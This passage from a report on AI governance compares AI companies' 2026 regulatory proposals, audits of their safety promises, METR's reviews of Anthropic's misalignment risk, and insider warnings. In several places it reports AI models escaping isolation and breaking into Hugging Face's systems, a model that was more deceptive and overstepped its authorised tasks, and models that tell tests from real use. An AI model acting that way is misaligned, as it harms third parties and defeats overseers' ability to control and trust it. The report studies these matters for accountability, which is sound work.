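| Google | Only the developer, which certifies its own model to FARO | Established audit firms every year | No specific reporting duty in the comparison | No explicit position on preemption |
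| Meta | Only the developer | No external audits | Little on public reporting | No position in the comparison |
| Microsoft (2023) | A licensing regulator | Outside testers, as part of licensing | Annual transparency reports and advance notice of large training runs | No position in the comparison |

### Who could stop a release

Anthropic's plan would give the government more power over releases than the other 2026 plans. *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarises the company's Advanced AI Framework, under which the government could "block or deter" the deployment of a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. The framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and the automation of AI research, which could worsen the other three risks. Anthropic adds that policymakers could start with lighter rules and tighten them as models advance.

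Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* uses the Federal Aviation Administration as a model for regulating AI. An aircraft has to pass technical tests before it carries passengers, and Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of an AI model that fails such tests. De and colleagues had found Anthropic comparing its safety practices to flight tests in 2025, and thought such comparisons helped to legitimise AI companies' authority. Amodei's essay uses the same comparison to argue for a regulator that could overrule the company.

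Amodei also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A government with the power to block dangerous models could also use it to punish a company it dislikes. Only months earlier, the president had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint published on 2 June, would have CAISI test the most capable models before release but would not allow it "to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release a model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. Pielemeier and colleagues list OpenAI as not having addressed whether CAISI could halt a release. That is true of the two OpenAI texts they cite, but the blueprint rules it out.

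OpenAI would also let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI missed a deadline for lack of staff or hardware. If CAISI could finish ten tests on time each year and companies released 25 models that needed one, 15 models could go out before CAISI had finished testing them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of the blueprint, concludes that the requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity. OpenAI partly anticipates this problem, since it would make the tests mandatory only after CAISI had enough expertise and resources. That would make missed deadlines rarer, but the tests would be voluntary until then.

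OpenAI relies on transparency and reporting requirements, rather than a veto, to hold developers accountable. Publication might well restrain a developer, because a company that ignored an official warning from CAISI would be in serious trouble if the model then did what the warning described. OpenAI also wants companies to stay free to share models with other evaluators before or alongside CAISI's review, so that testing does not depend on "a single institutional gatekeeper".

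By the autumn both companies were asking for limits on development as well as on release. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that governments should set shared standards for when development should slow or stop (Lehane, 2026). He did not name an authority that could order a company to stop. In November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people.

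The same month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five parts:

- risk assessments
- testing and audits
- outside evaluators who work inside the companies
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors
- a managed pace for AI development as a whole.

Google's plan gives the government less control. As Pielemeier and colleagues describe it, a developer would certify its own model to FARO before any "significantly more capable" release, and the government would gain no discretionary power to block it. Meta rejects any review before release. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues in "The Future Is for Everyone" that delaying a release "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead. Meta would instead have companies lend the government their models and technical staff during training.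 Officials might learn of a dangerous capability sooner than under OpenAI's plan, but they could only advise.

Microsoft's 2023 blueprint was stricter than Anthropic's June plan in one respect. It proposed a new regulator that would license both powerful models and the data centres used to train them. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, has since criticised governments' current patchwork approach as "regulation without transparent or complete rules", but this doesn't show whether Microsoft still wants licences.

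### Audits and disclosure

An auditor can check whether a model is dangerous or whether a company has followed its own policy. Under Google's plan, auditors would at first concentrate on compliance with the policy. They would catch decoupling, where a company publishes a policy and ignores it. But a company that promised one day of testing and did it would pass, even if the model needed a month of testing. The plan would also give audited companies three procedural protections.

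Anthropic wants at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of each developer's tests and risk reports. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Anthropic gives the most detail of the five on keeping assessors independent, and it proposes measures such as assigning them at random. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one who is too critical, an old problem that random assignment addresses.

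In September Amodei promised outside evaluators, whom he calls embedded evaluators, continuing access. They would also watch how a company trains its models, much as banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks. An embedded evaluator can see a training run going wrong, while an annual auditor would learn about it only months later. By November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

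OpenAI proposes an annual outside audit of large developers, covering their legal duties and their own safety frameworks, and separate technical assessments of progress towards recursive self-improvement. CAISI would certify the assessors and receive their findings, so officials would learn more than the public. The public would get safety frameworks and transparency reports, from which companies could remove trade secrets and anything that endangers security. Some redaction is unavoidable because a full account of how a model helps to make a weapon would be dangerous. But if the company decides what to remove, readers have to trust it on the points they wanted to check.

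Companies would also have to report incidents. Anthropic would give them 15 days to report the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let a thief run it. OpenAI wants developers to report critical safety incidents involving models in use. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that terms like "critical safety incident" are hard to define. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but four years later the US still had no settled definition of a critical cyber incident.

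The 2026 plans are more specific about accountability than the documents De and colleagues read. Anthropic proposes civil penalties that depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. OpenAI asks for "enforceable consequences" without naming an amount, and opposes blanket protection from liability for severe harm. Both also want legal protection for employees who report safety failures. But penalties for breaking safety rules do not compensate people harmed by a model, and Pielemeier and colleagues still think the most urgent need is to assign responsibility and liability clearly.

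### State laws and the federal government

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the laws on advanced AI that California, New York and Illinois passed, but they disagree about what should happen to such laws later. Under OpenAI's approach, which it calls "reverse federalism", states first pass similar laws that together form a national standard in practice, and Congress then adopts it. In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) supports federal preemption at that point, so a federal law would override state laws on the same risks. States would keep control of matters such as child safety, energy and education.

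Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, said every state law should contain a public safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. Lehane warned states against adding much more, because differing laws would confuse consumers and use up money that companies, especially small ones, could spend on safety. States also lack access to classified information, which some tests for weapons risks require.

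This July essay advised states to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. In September OpenAI nevertheless endorsed SB 813, a California bill to designate independent organisations that can assess AI risks. Lehane still preferred a federal system, but said OpenAI had reconsidered some bills after a jump in AI capabilities. The company may have learned from events, but it may also have expected the bill to become law anyway, since the legislature had already approved it.

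Anthropic would accept preemption only if Congress passed a law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. If Congress adopted OpenAI's June blueprint, the federal law would, under OpenAI's approach, preempt a state law that let officials block a dangerous model, because both laws would cover the same risk. Under Anthropic's condition, the state law should survive, because the federal law would not give officials that power. Both companies can therefore call for strong national rules and still disagree about whether a stricter state law should stand.

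Some companies also propose international measures. Pielemeier and colleagues report that Anthropic suggests a treaty with China to slow recursive self-improvement, similar to the Cold War agreements that limited nuclear missiles. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements and incident reports across countries, with the United States in the lead. Meta's statement covers only cooperation between American laboratories and the US government.

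### Which companies would bear the burden

The rules Anthropic proposes would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and only if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A start-up below both financial thresholds would be exempt, however powerful its model. OpenAI also wants to limit the rules to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories".

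These limits partly answer the charge of regulatory capture, since a leading company that wanted to use paperwork to drive start-ups out of business would not exempt them. But the limits also leave a gap, because a small company's model might help someone make a weapon just as well as a large company's, particularly if training becomes cheaper.

Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators and in the same sentence called on governments to require them of other leading developers. Denicolò's signalling model predicts this behaviour from a company that can take a precaution more easily than its competitors can. A company would also do this if it thought the precaution essential and feared losing customers to less careful rivals.

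Some of OpenAI's requests could burden its rivals more than itself. It wants federal agencies to stop using advanced AI systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign a voluntary testing agreement with CAISI, and a competitor without one could lose government sales until it caught up. OpenAI and Anthropic also support export controls on advanced chips, and these controls hold back Chinese developers. Both policies have a security argument behind them and would also help American companies that already have the chips and contracts.

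Other duties would apply to OpenAI first. In 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, its models escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident showed the need for a rule that Lehane later requested, which would require developers to promptly tell any organisation whose security their models have breached in this way.

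After the same incident, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed security duties for developers, services that host models, businesses that build on those models, and users. De and colleagues had noticed OpenAI and its competitors dividing responsibility in much the same way, but the new proposal also includes developers and asks each group to secure only the systems it controls. That limit is reasonable for a business that leaves its passwords exposed, but it would be much less reasonable as an answer to Hugging Face, which was the victim of a model in someone else's laboratory.

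In 2023, Microsoft proposed that companies should know their cloud, customers and content, a requirement that would have applied to its own large cloud business. Meta's plan would impose the fewest duties of the five, and it is the only one to call explicitly for cooperation with law enforcement over security incidents.

### The companies' reasons and the critics' answers

Anthropic explains its demand for stricter rules as a response to evidence. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. The company therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their tests and report incidents. Amodei concluded that disclosure was no longer enough after Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities in 2026, including some in every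 major operating system and browser.

In September Amodei gave two further reasons for slowing down: AI was speeding up the development of AI, and the Hugging Face incident showed what a more capable group of misaligned agents might do. Anyone can check that these events took place, but doing so does not settle whether they call for the particular rules Anthropic wants.

OpenAI openly connects regulation with public acceptance. Lehane writes that technical leadership will matter little if people, institutions and governments do not trust AI enough to adopt it, and calls strong safeguards part of the infrastructure for adoption. Lehane also argues that public rules would reduce the concentration of power, because the leading laboratories now largely write their own rules.

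Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that good conduct can spread between companies without any law, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He says the method works best for a leading company, although being ahead also speeds up the field. The evidence for this theory is his own recollection, and he has an interest in its being believed.

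Critics suspect that the appeals serve the companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (PBS News, 2026) summarises an Associated Press analysis of 28 September that drew on experts, analysts and former government evaluators. According to the summary, the two companies appeared to be seeking public favour and setting the terms for their own safety protocols in an unregulated market. The companies' own texts support much of this. OpenAI says it needs public trust, and a company that publishes a plan for its own regulation is proposing terms. But a sincere company would also do both, so the important question is whether the terms are good for the public.

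Stanciuc (2026) similarly wrote in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that a company that asks for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Stanciuc also listed compulsory alignment tests before deployment among OpenAI's requests to Congress, but Lehane's post describes such a test as a step that OpenAI had introduced for its own model, Astra, before wider use inside the company. A company can lift its own safeguard whenever it likes, which it could not do with one that Congress had imposed.

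In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questioned whether the industry should police itself. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, had made a profit in two consecutive quarters, and described a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei's September essay gives this criticism some support. In it, he promises that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which for the leading company means keeping its lead. However, it would be very hard to persuade that company to accept a slowdown that ended its lead.

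Amodei replies that Anthropic has faced accusations of hype and regulatory capture for years and has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Embedded evaluators are a better answer than this history because they will let outsiders compare the company's conduct with its promises, but only if the evaluators are allowed to publish what they find.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei begins by asserting, more than arguing, that AI has great potential and that things will go well if everyone does their job. Both pacing essays open with hopes of curing disease. These hopes may be well founded, but by opening with them Amodei makes the case for building AI before the reader has weighed the case against it.

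Mowshowitz was less critical than some other outside readers. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, he wrote that OpenAI's June document far exceeded expectations, but warned that a lot depended on how the government carried it out.

Another objection would remain even if every company were sincere. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quoted Altman's view that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to use it. Austin replied that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Austin wants AI governance to be at least representative, transparent and accountable. Of these, the companies' plans offer the most on transparency. For representation, OpenAI relies on Congress and government agencies, and argues that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI. This would give voters an indirect say, which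 is more than they have over a company's internal policy. But Austin criticized officials as well as executives, because both were making these decisions in private.

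## Audits of whether companies keep their safety promises

How well an AI company scores in an audit of its safety promises depends partly on what the auditor counts as keeping one. OpenAI scored 83% in an audit that searched its publications for evidence that it had kept its promises to the White House. It scored 33% in another that compared its safety framework with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Both audits relied on documents OpenAI chose to publish. Evaluators from METR have seen more than published documents at Anthropic, but the company has a say in what they may report.

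### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test their own models for dangerous behaviour by attacking them (red-teaming), to protect model weights, and to report what their models could and could not do. They said they would follow the commitments until regulation on the same issues took effect. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether they kept them.

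Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 companies. They used only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

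One indicator comes from a promise to empower "trust and safety teams". A company earned the point if its documents named such a team and indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google and Inflection passed, on evidence such as safety assessments built into the process before a model's launch. The other 14 companies scored zero, including OpenAI, which came first overall. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Except for public reporting on their models, the companies had not promised to publish proof.

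The average score was 53%, and scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for advanced AI, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, which may partly explain its low score.

Protection of model weights had the lowest average score, 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but with 11 zeros and no company above two-thirds, the average cannot exceed 21%.) It is sensible for companies to withhold some details, because a full account of their defences would help thieves. But each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed something. A few signatories develop hardly any models of their own, so the commitment made little sense for them.

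Some scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many of them because they made no audio or image models. Meta's work with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

Two indicators are directly relevant to public trust. Every company earned the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which also helps to promote the models, but none earned the point for supporting efforts to help citizens understand the technology and its limits.

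A perfect audit score would not show that a promise had changed what a company did, since the company might have red-teamed its models anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making commitments, partly so that outsiders can see what the companies did differently.

### Ratings of safety frameworks

Safety frameworks should be easier to audit than the White House commitments because each company writes its own and can be as specific as it likes. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report*, written for governments (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

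In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, covering how companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks. They adapted the criteria from industries with decades of experience managing danger. One criterion asks whether the framework states the maximum risk the company will accept, for example as an amount of economic damage from cyberattacks or a number of deaths from chemical weapons. Most frameworks use words like "severe" without defining them, and every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance.

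Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. These scores are low, but the standard was deliberately demanding, so Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best provision on each criterion from the 12 frameworks. Anthropic could therefore gain 20 points by copying provisions that other companies already have.

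Much of the shortfall comes from phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", which often appear in passages about pausing development or other important decisions. If a company says only that it "may consider" a pause, nothing it does can break that promise. None of the 12 frameworks included a promise to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

The scores cover only the text, so a careless company with ambitious documents would outscore a careful one with modest documents. In its framework, xAI promised to share evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing them. The researchers also disclose a conflict of interest, because their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of the technology company G42, which came third.

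The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and five of them also answered its survey. Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators that they weighted by their own judgement. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

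| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | Not a signatory | 16% | F |

OpenAI and Anthropic do better than most companies in each audit, but the audits measure different things. Meta's framework scores slightly higher than Google's because it sets out concrete scenarios in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe, but Meta falls well behind in the broader index.

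That index has weaknesses as a test of whether companies keep their promises. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, but declining to sign it breaks no promise. The institute also keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how far the reviewers disagreed. Still, the reviewers thought that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct and their positions on legislation.

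### Rewriting the promise

A company can avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. In February 2025, a draft of xAI's safety framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's limits for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published the next month, no longer contained them. xAI had not broken a binding rule, because the limits were only in a draft.

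Google DeepMind also loosened its framework in 2025. In the older version, the company said it would update a model's safety case through red-teaming. In the newer one, it said it "may" do so if it thought this necessary. The new text also lets the company justify a release on the grounds that the model adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. If every company reasoned like this, standards could fall gradually from release to release without any single large drop.

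Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the best-documented history. The company presented the original 2023 version as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. The company had to stop if a model became dangerous enough to need safeguards that were not ready.

By May 2025 the policy had reached version 2.2, which came first in Stelling and colleagues' ratings. It gave a Responsible Scaling Officer the job of approving training and deployment decisions, and let staff report violations anonymously. It also provided for an outside review, about once a year, of whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, but not whether they worked. In December the company added a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, as laws began to require such documents.

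Version 3 of Anthropic's safety policy, released in February 2026, removed the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic published a long explanation with it, and Stelling and colleagues contrast this openness with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and some of these companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

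The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called this a "moving goalpost" and asked Anthropic to restore the commitment. Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. In October 2026 the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed the change among nine complaints about Anthropic. He added that the December framework was weaker than the main policy and did not bind the company's internal use of models.

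*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's long reply to Calvin, in which he defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. This defence has some merit, since a rule written in 2023 may require a pause for a reason that later turns out to be unimportant, and a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. Withdrawing a promise openly is also more honest than keeping it on the website and ignoring it. But it was already obvious in 2023 that rivals might carry on, and the promise had helped Anthropic's reputation for more than two years. People who trusted the company because it had promised to stop now have to trust its judgement about when stopping is worthwhile.

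Anthropic's policy has kept changing. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists revised thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and changes to the redaction rules. Such revisions may tighten or loosen a policy, but either way an auditor has to find out which version applied when the company made a given decision.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's August report argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low. On misalignment (AI systems acting against their makers' intentions), it argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm. It adds that severe misalignment Anthropic has missed is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from any that remains. In the report, Anthropic's own model, Claude, also reviews the argument.

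METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk had been low in July. This was their best guess, and they based it mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The reassurance therefore applies to the models of July 2026 and weakens as models become more capable.

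The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Audits of published documents would miss such examples. Wang and colleagues warned that companies may do more than they disclose, but in this case the undisclosed material made the company look worse.

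Still, the public version contained unflattering admissions. Mowshowitz lists several in *Anthropic Risk Report*, including that Anthropic had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and that AI agents had worked unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. A company interested only in its image would have had good reason to leave these out.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, since they worked only from the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But even an unused veto can influence a review, because evaluators who hope to work with the company again have a reason to be tactful.

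Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive the better access that Amodei had promised in September. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The team's first results appeared on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR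 had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

That is a legitimate worry, particularly for a company that says AI is advancing too quickly. It also means readers have to take METR's word for much of the reasoning. But the new terms let METR disclose that Anthropic has made redactions and whether METR's findings depend on them, so readers know roughly how much they are missing. They could not have known this if Anthropic had quietly vetoed a review under the old terms.

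### How independent METR is

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and holds no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

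METR's record is some evidence against the first charge. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from automated research, and the autumn reviews were also critical. An organisation that wanted to please Anthropic would have written something milder. But METR accepted the company's main conclusion in both autumn reviews, and outsiders cannot see enough of the evidence to judge whether less friendly reviewers would have accepted it too.

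Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions address financial conflicts of interest better than they address friendships between evaluators and company staff. Using several evaluators would help. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

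Adding more embedded evaluators would not answer the criticism that they lack authority, because the company can send them home, which a bank cannot do with its supervisors. Rost considers voluntary commitments the weakest institutional design of the six arrangements in that comparison. In Rost's account, accountability requires that outsiders can observe a company's conduct, make the company justify it before a competent body, and impose consequences. METR can do much of the first and some of the second, but the only penalty it can impose is embarrassment, and even that depends on what Anthropic lets it publish.

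Even a fully independent auditor would find it hard to assess whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Financial auditors check accounts against accepted rules, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring this risk. Companies also do not make standardised claims about it that an auditor could cleanly verify or refute. Cotra therefore wants companies to open more of the evidence to scrutiny instead of asking the public to rely on an evaluator's private judgement. Auditing is harder still because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models have become better at telling tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

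### Delays as costly signals

In autumn 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic held something back, which could be a costly signal that they take safety seriously.

On 28 September, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped plans for an October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

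This is good evidence against pure decoupling, since a failed test stopped a release. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI sacrificed profit for safety, because a purely commercial company might well have made the same choice. A model that lies to its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and a senator was already investigating OpenAI after its models broke into Hugging Face. A better test would be whether the company holds back a model that customers would love and that fails only on a danger they never see, such as help with biological weapons.

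Anthropic's delay came earlier in a model's development. On 30 November Amodei announced, in his second essay on pacing, that the company had put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This partly answered David Sacks's challenge in September.

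The AI Futures Project (2026), a group of forecasters, modelled the effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*. It estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay's length. The estimate depends on the forecasters' assumptions, but a small effect is plausible because research continues while the training run is on hold. If the estimate is right, the delay did little for safety, apart from whatever Anthropic fixed in the meantime.

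The delay could still be a useful signal if Anthropic gave up a lot by delaying. Its planned share sale made it an awkward time to postpone a product, but if the delay barely slowed the company's progress, Anthropic may not have given up much. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the run would have started in November. METR's embedded staff might be able to, which is a good argument for having them there.

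In the exchange with Calvin, Amodei gave a longer list of costly acts, including adopting strong biological safeguards, delaying the release of the Mythos model, losing the Defense Department contract and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He acknowledged that critics could find an ulterior motive for each one. Mowshowitz accepts that the acts had substantial costs, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced the company to act as it did.

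Calvin's list included spending by Anthropic that would speed up AI development, such as deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and heavy investment in faster AI research. Amodei called these ordinary business that predated his call for a slower pace. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled some other episodes better, including a letter to Congress that blamed hacking by Claude on a misconfiguration and denied that it was evidence of misaligned goals. The company later retracted part of the letter. That letter may matter more than a six-week delay to a legislator deciding how far to rely on a company's safety narrative, because it was Anthropic's account to the government of harm done by its own model.

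### What insiders think

Employees know far more than outside auditors, and some have given up their jobs to express their doubts. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reported that by early October David Robinson had left OpenAI and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

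Robinson's departure is particularly relevant to the audits because Robinson had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, and outside graders give companies credit for such documents. That credit looks less justified when the person responsible for the reports says the culture behind them is broken. Still, "broken" is a general judgement rather than an allegation that OpenAI violated a particular commitment, and an auditor could not check it without more detail.

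Resignations carry weight as evidence because people who leave give up a job and a chance to influence events. But they are a biased sample, since employees who think their company is behaving well stay and rarely make the news. Others who stay may keep quiet about their doubts because they have money and careers at stake. Evan Hubinger, who has stayed at Anthropic and leads alignment science there, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk. His view of present risk broadly matches METR's, but he is much more pessimistic about the future than most corporate safety pages are.

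In November, Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed anyone could safely release the companies' strongest internal models, which had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Axios did not say how many employees held these views. Fears about a model's power can also help advertise it, though reports that companies struggle to control their models are unlikely to reassure business customers. Anthropic responded that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. That is true, and it means that withholding a release settles little. The company may still use the model on its own computers, and most published promises cover internal use less fully.

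On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier laboratories. If many left, their departures would clearly signal distrust to the public. But the public would also lose some of its best-informed witnesses, and the companies would lose the people most likely to object to a weak test or a rewritten threshold.

### The Paris Call

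Three years after the White House commitments, companies were still signing promises that would be hard to audit. On 9 November 2026, ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk (The Next Web, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*).

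Wang and colleagues had recommended in 2025 that commitments name a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. A commitment to act "where appropriate" does neither, and similar phrases lowered the scores of many safety frameworks. The promise to share alerts is more useful, since a company that conceals a serious incident risks being caught when the incident becomes public. The Call's breadth is also limited, because Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign it. Most of the governments with real power over the leading developers have therefore promised nothing under it.

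## Public consultation and company structure as sources of democratic credibility

Outside evaluators can inform the public about an AI company, but they do not give the public a say in its decisions. Some companies have tried to offer one, either by consulting the public on how their models should behave or by giving a separate body power over the company. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) documents consultations commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, sets out the basic argument that people affected by a policy have a right to discuss it and to understand the reasons for it. A company that acts on what it hears can claim some of the legitimacy that comes from participation.

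The strength of a claim to democratic credibility depends on who took part, who set the agenda, whether the result was binding, and whether anyone could appeal. A national election does well on all four because most adults can vote, any party can raise an issue, the losers leave office, and courts hear complaints. A customer survey does badly because the company picks the questions and can ignore the answers.

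### What the companies asked the public

| Exercise | Participants | Who set the agenda | What the company reported changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI (Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023) | 1,002 US adults | Researchers chose the topic, and participants wrote most of the statements | One principle used to train Claude 3 |
| Democratic Inputs grants (OpenAI, 2023) | Ten teams, which recruited their own participants | The teams, within OpenAI's theme | A new team to continue the work |
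| Collective alignment (OpenAI, 2025) | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | OpenAI | Parts of its rules for model behaviour |
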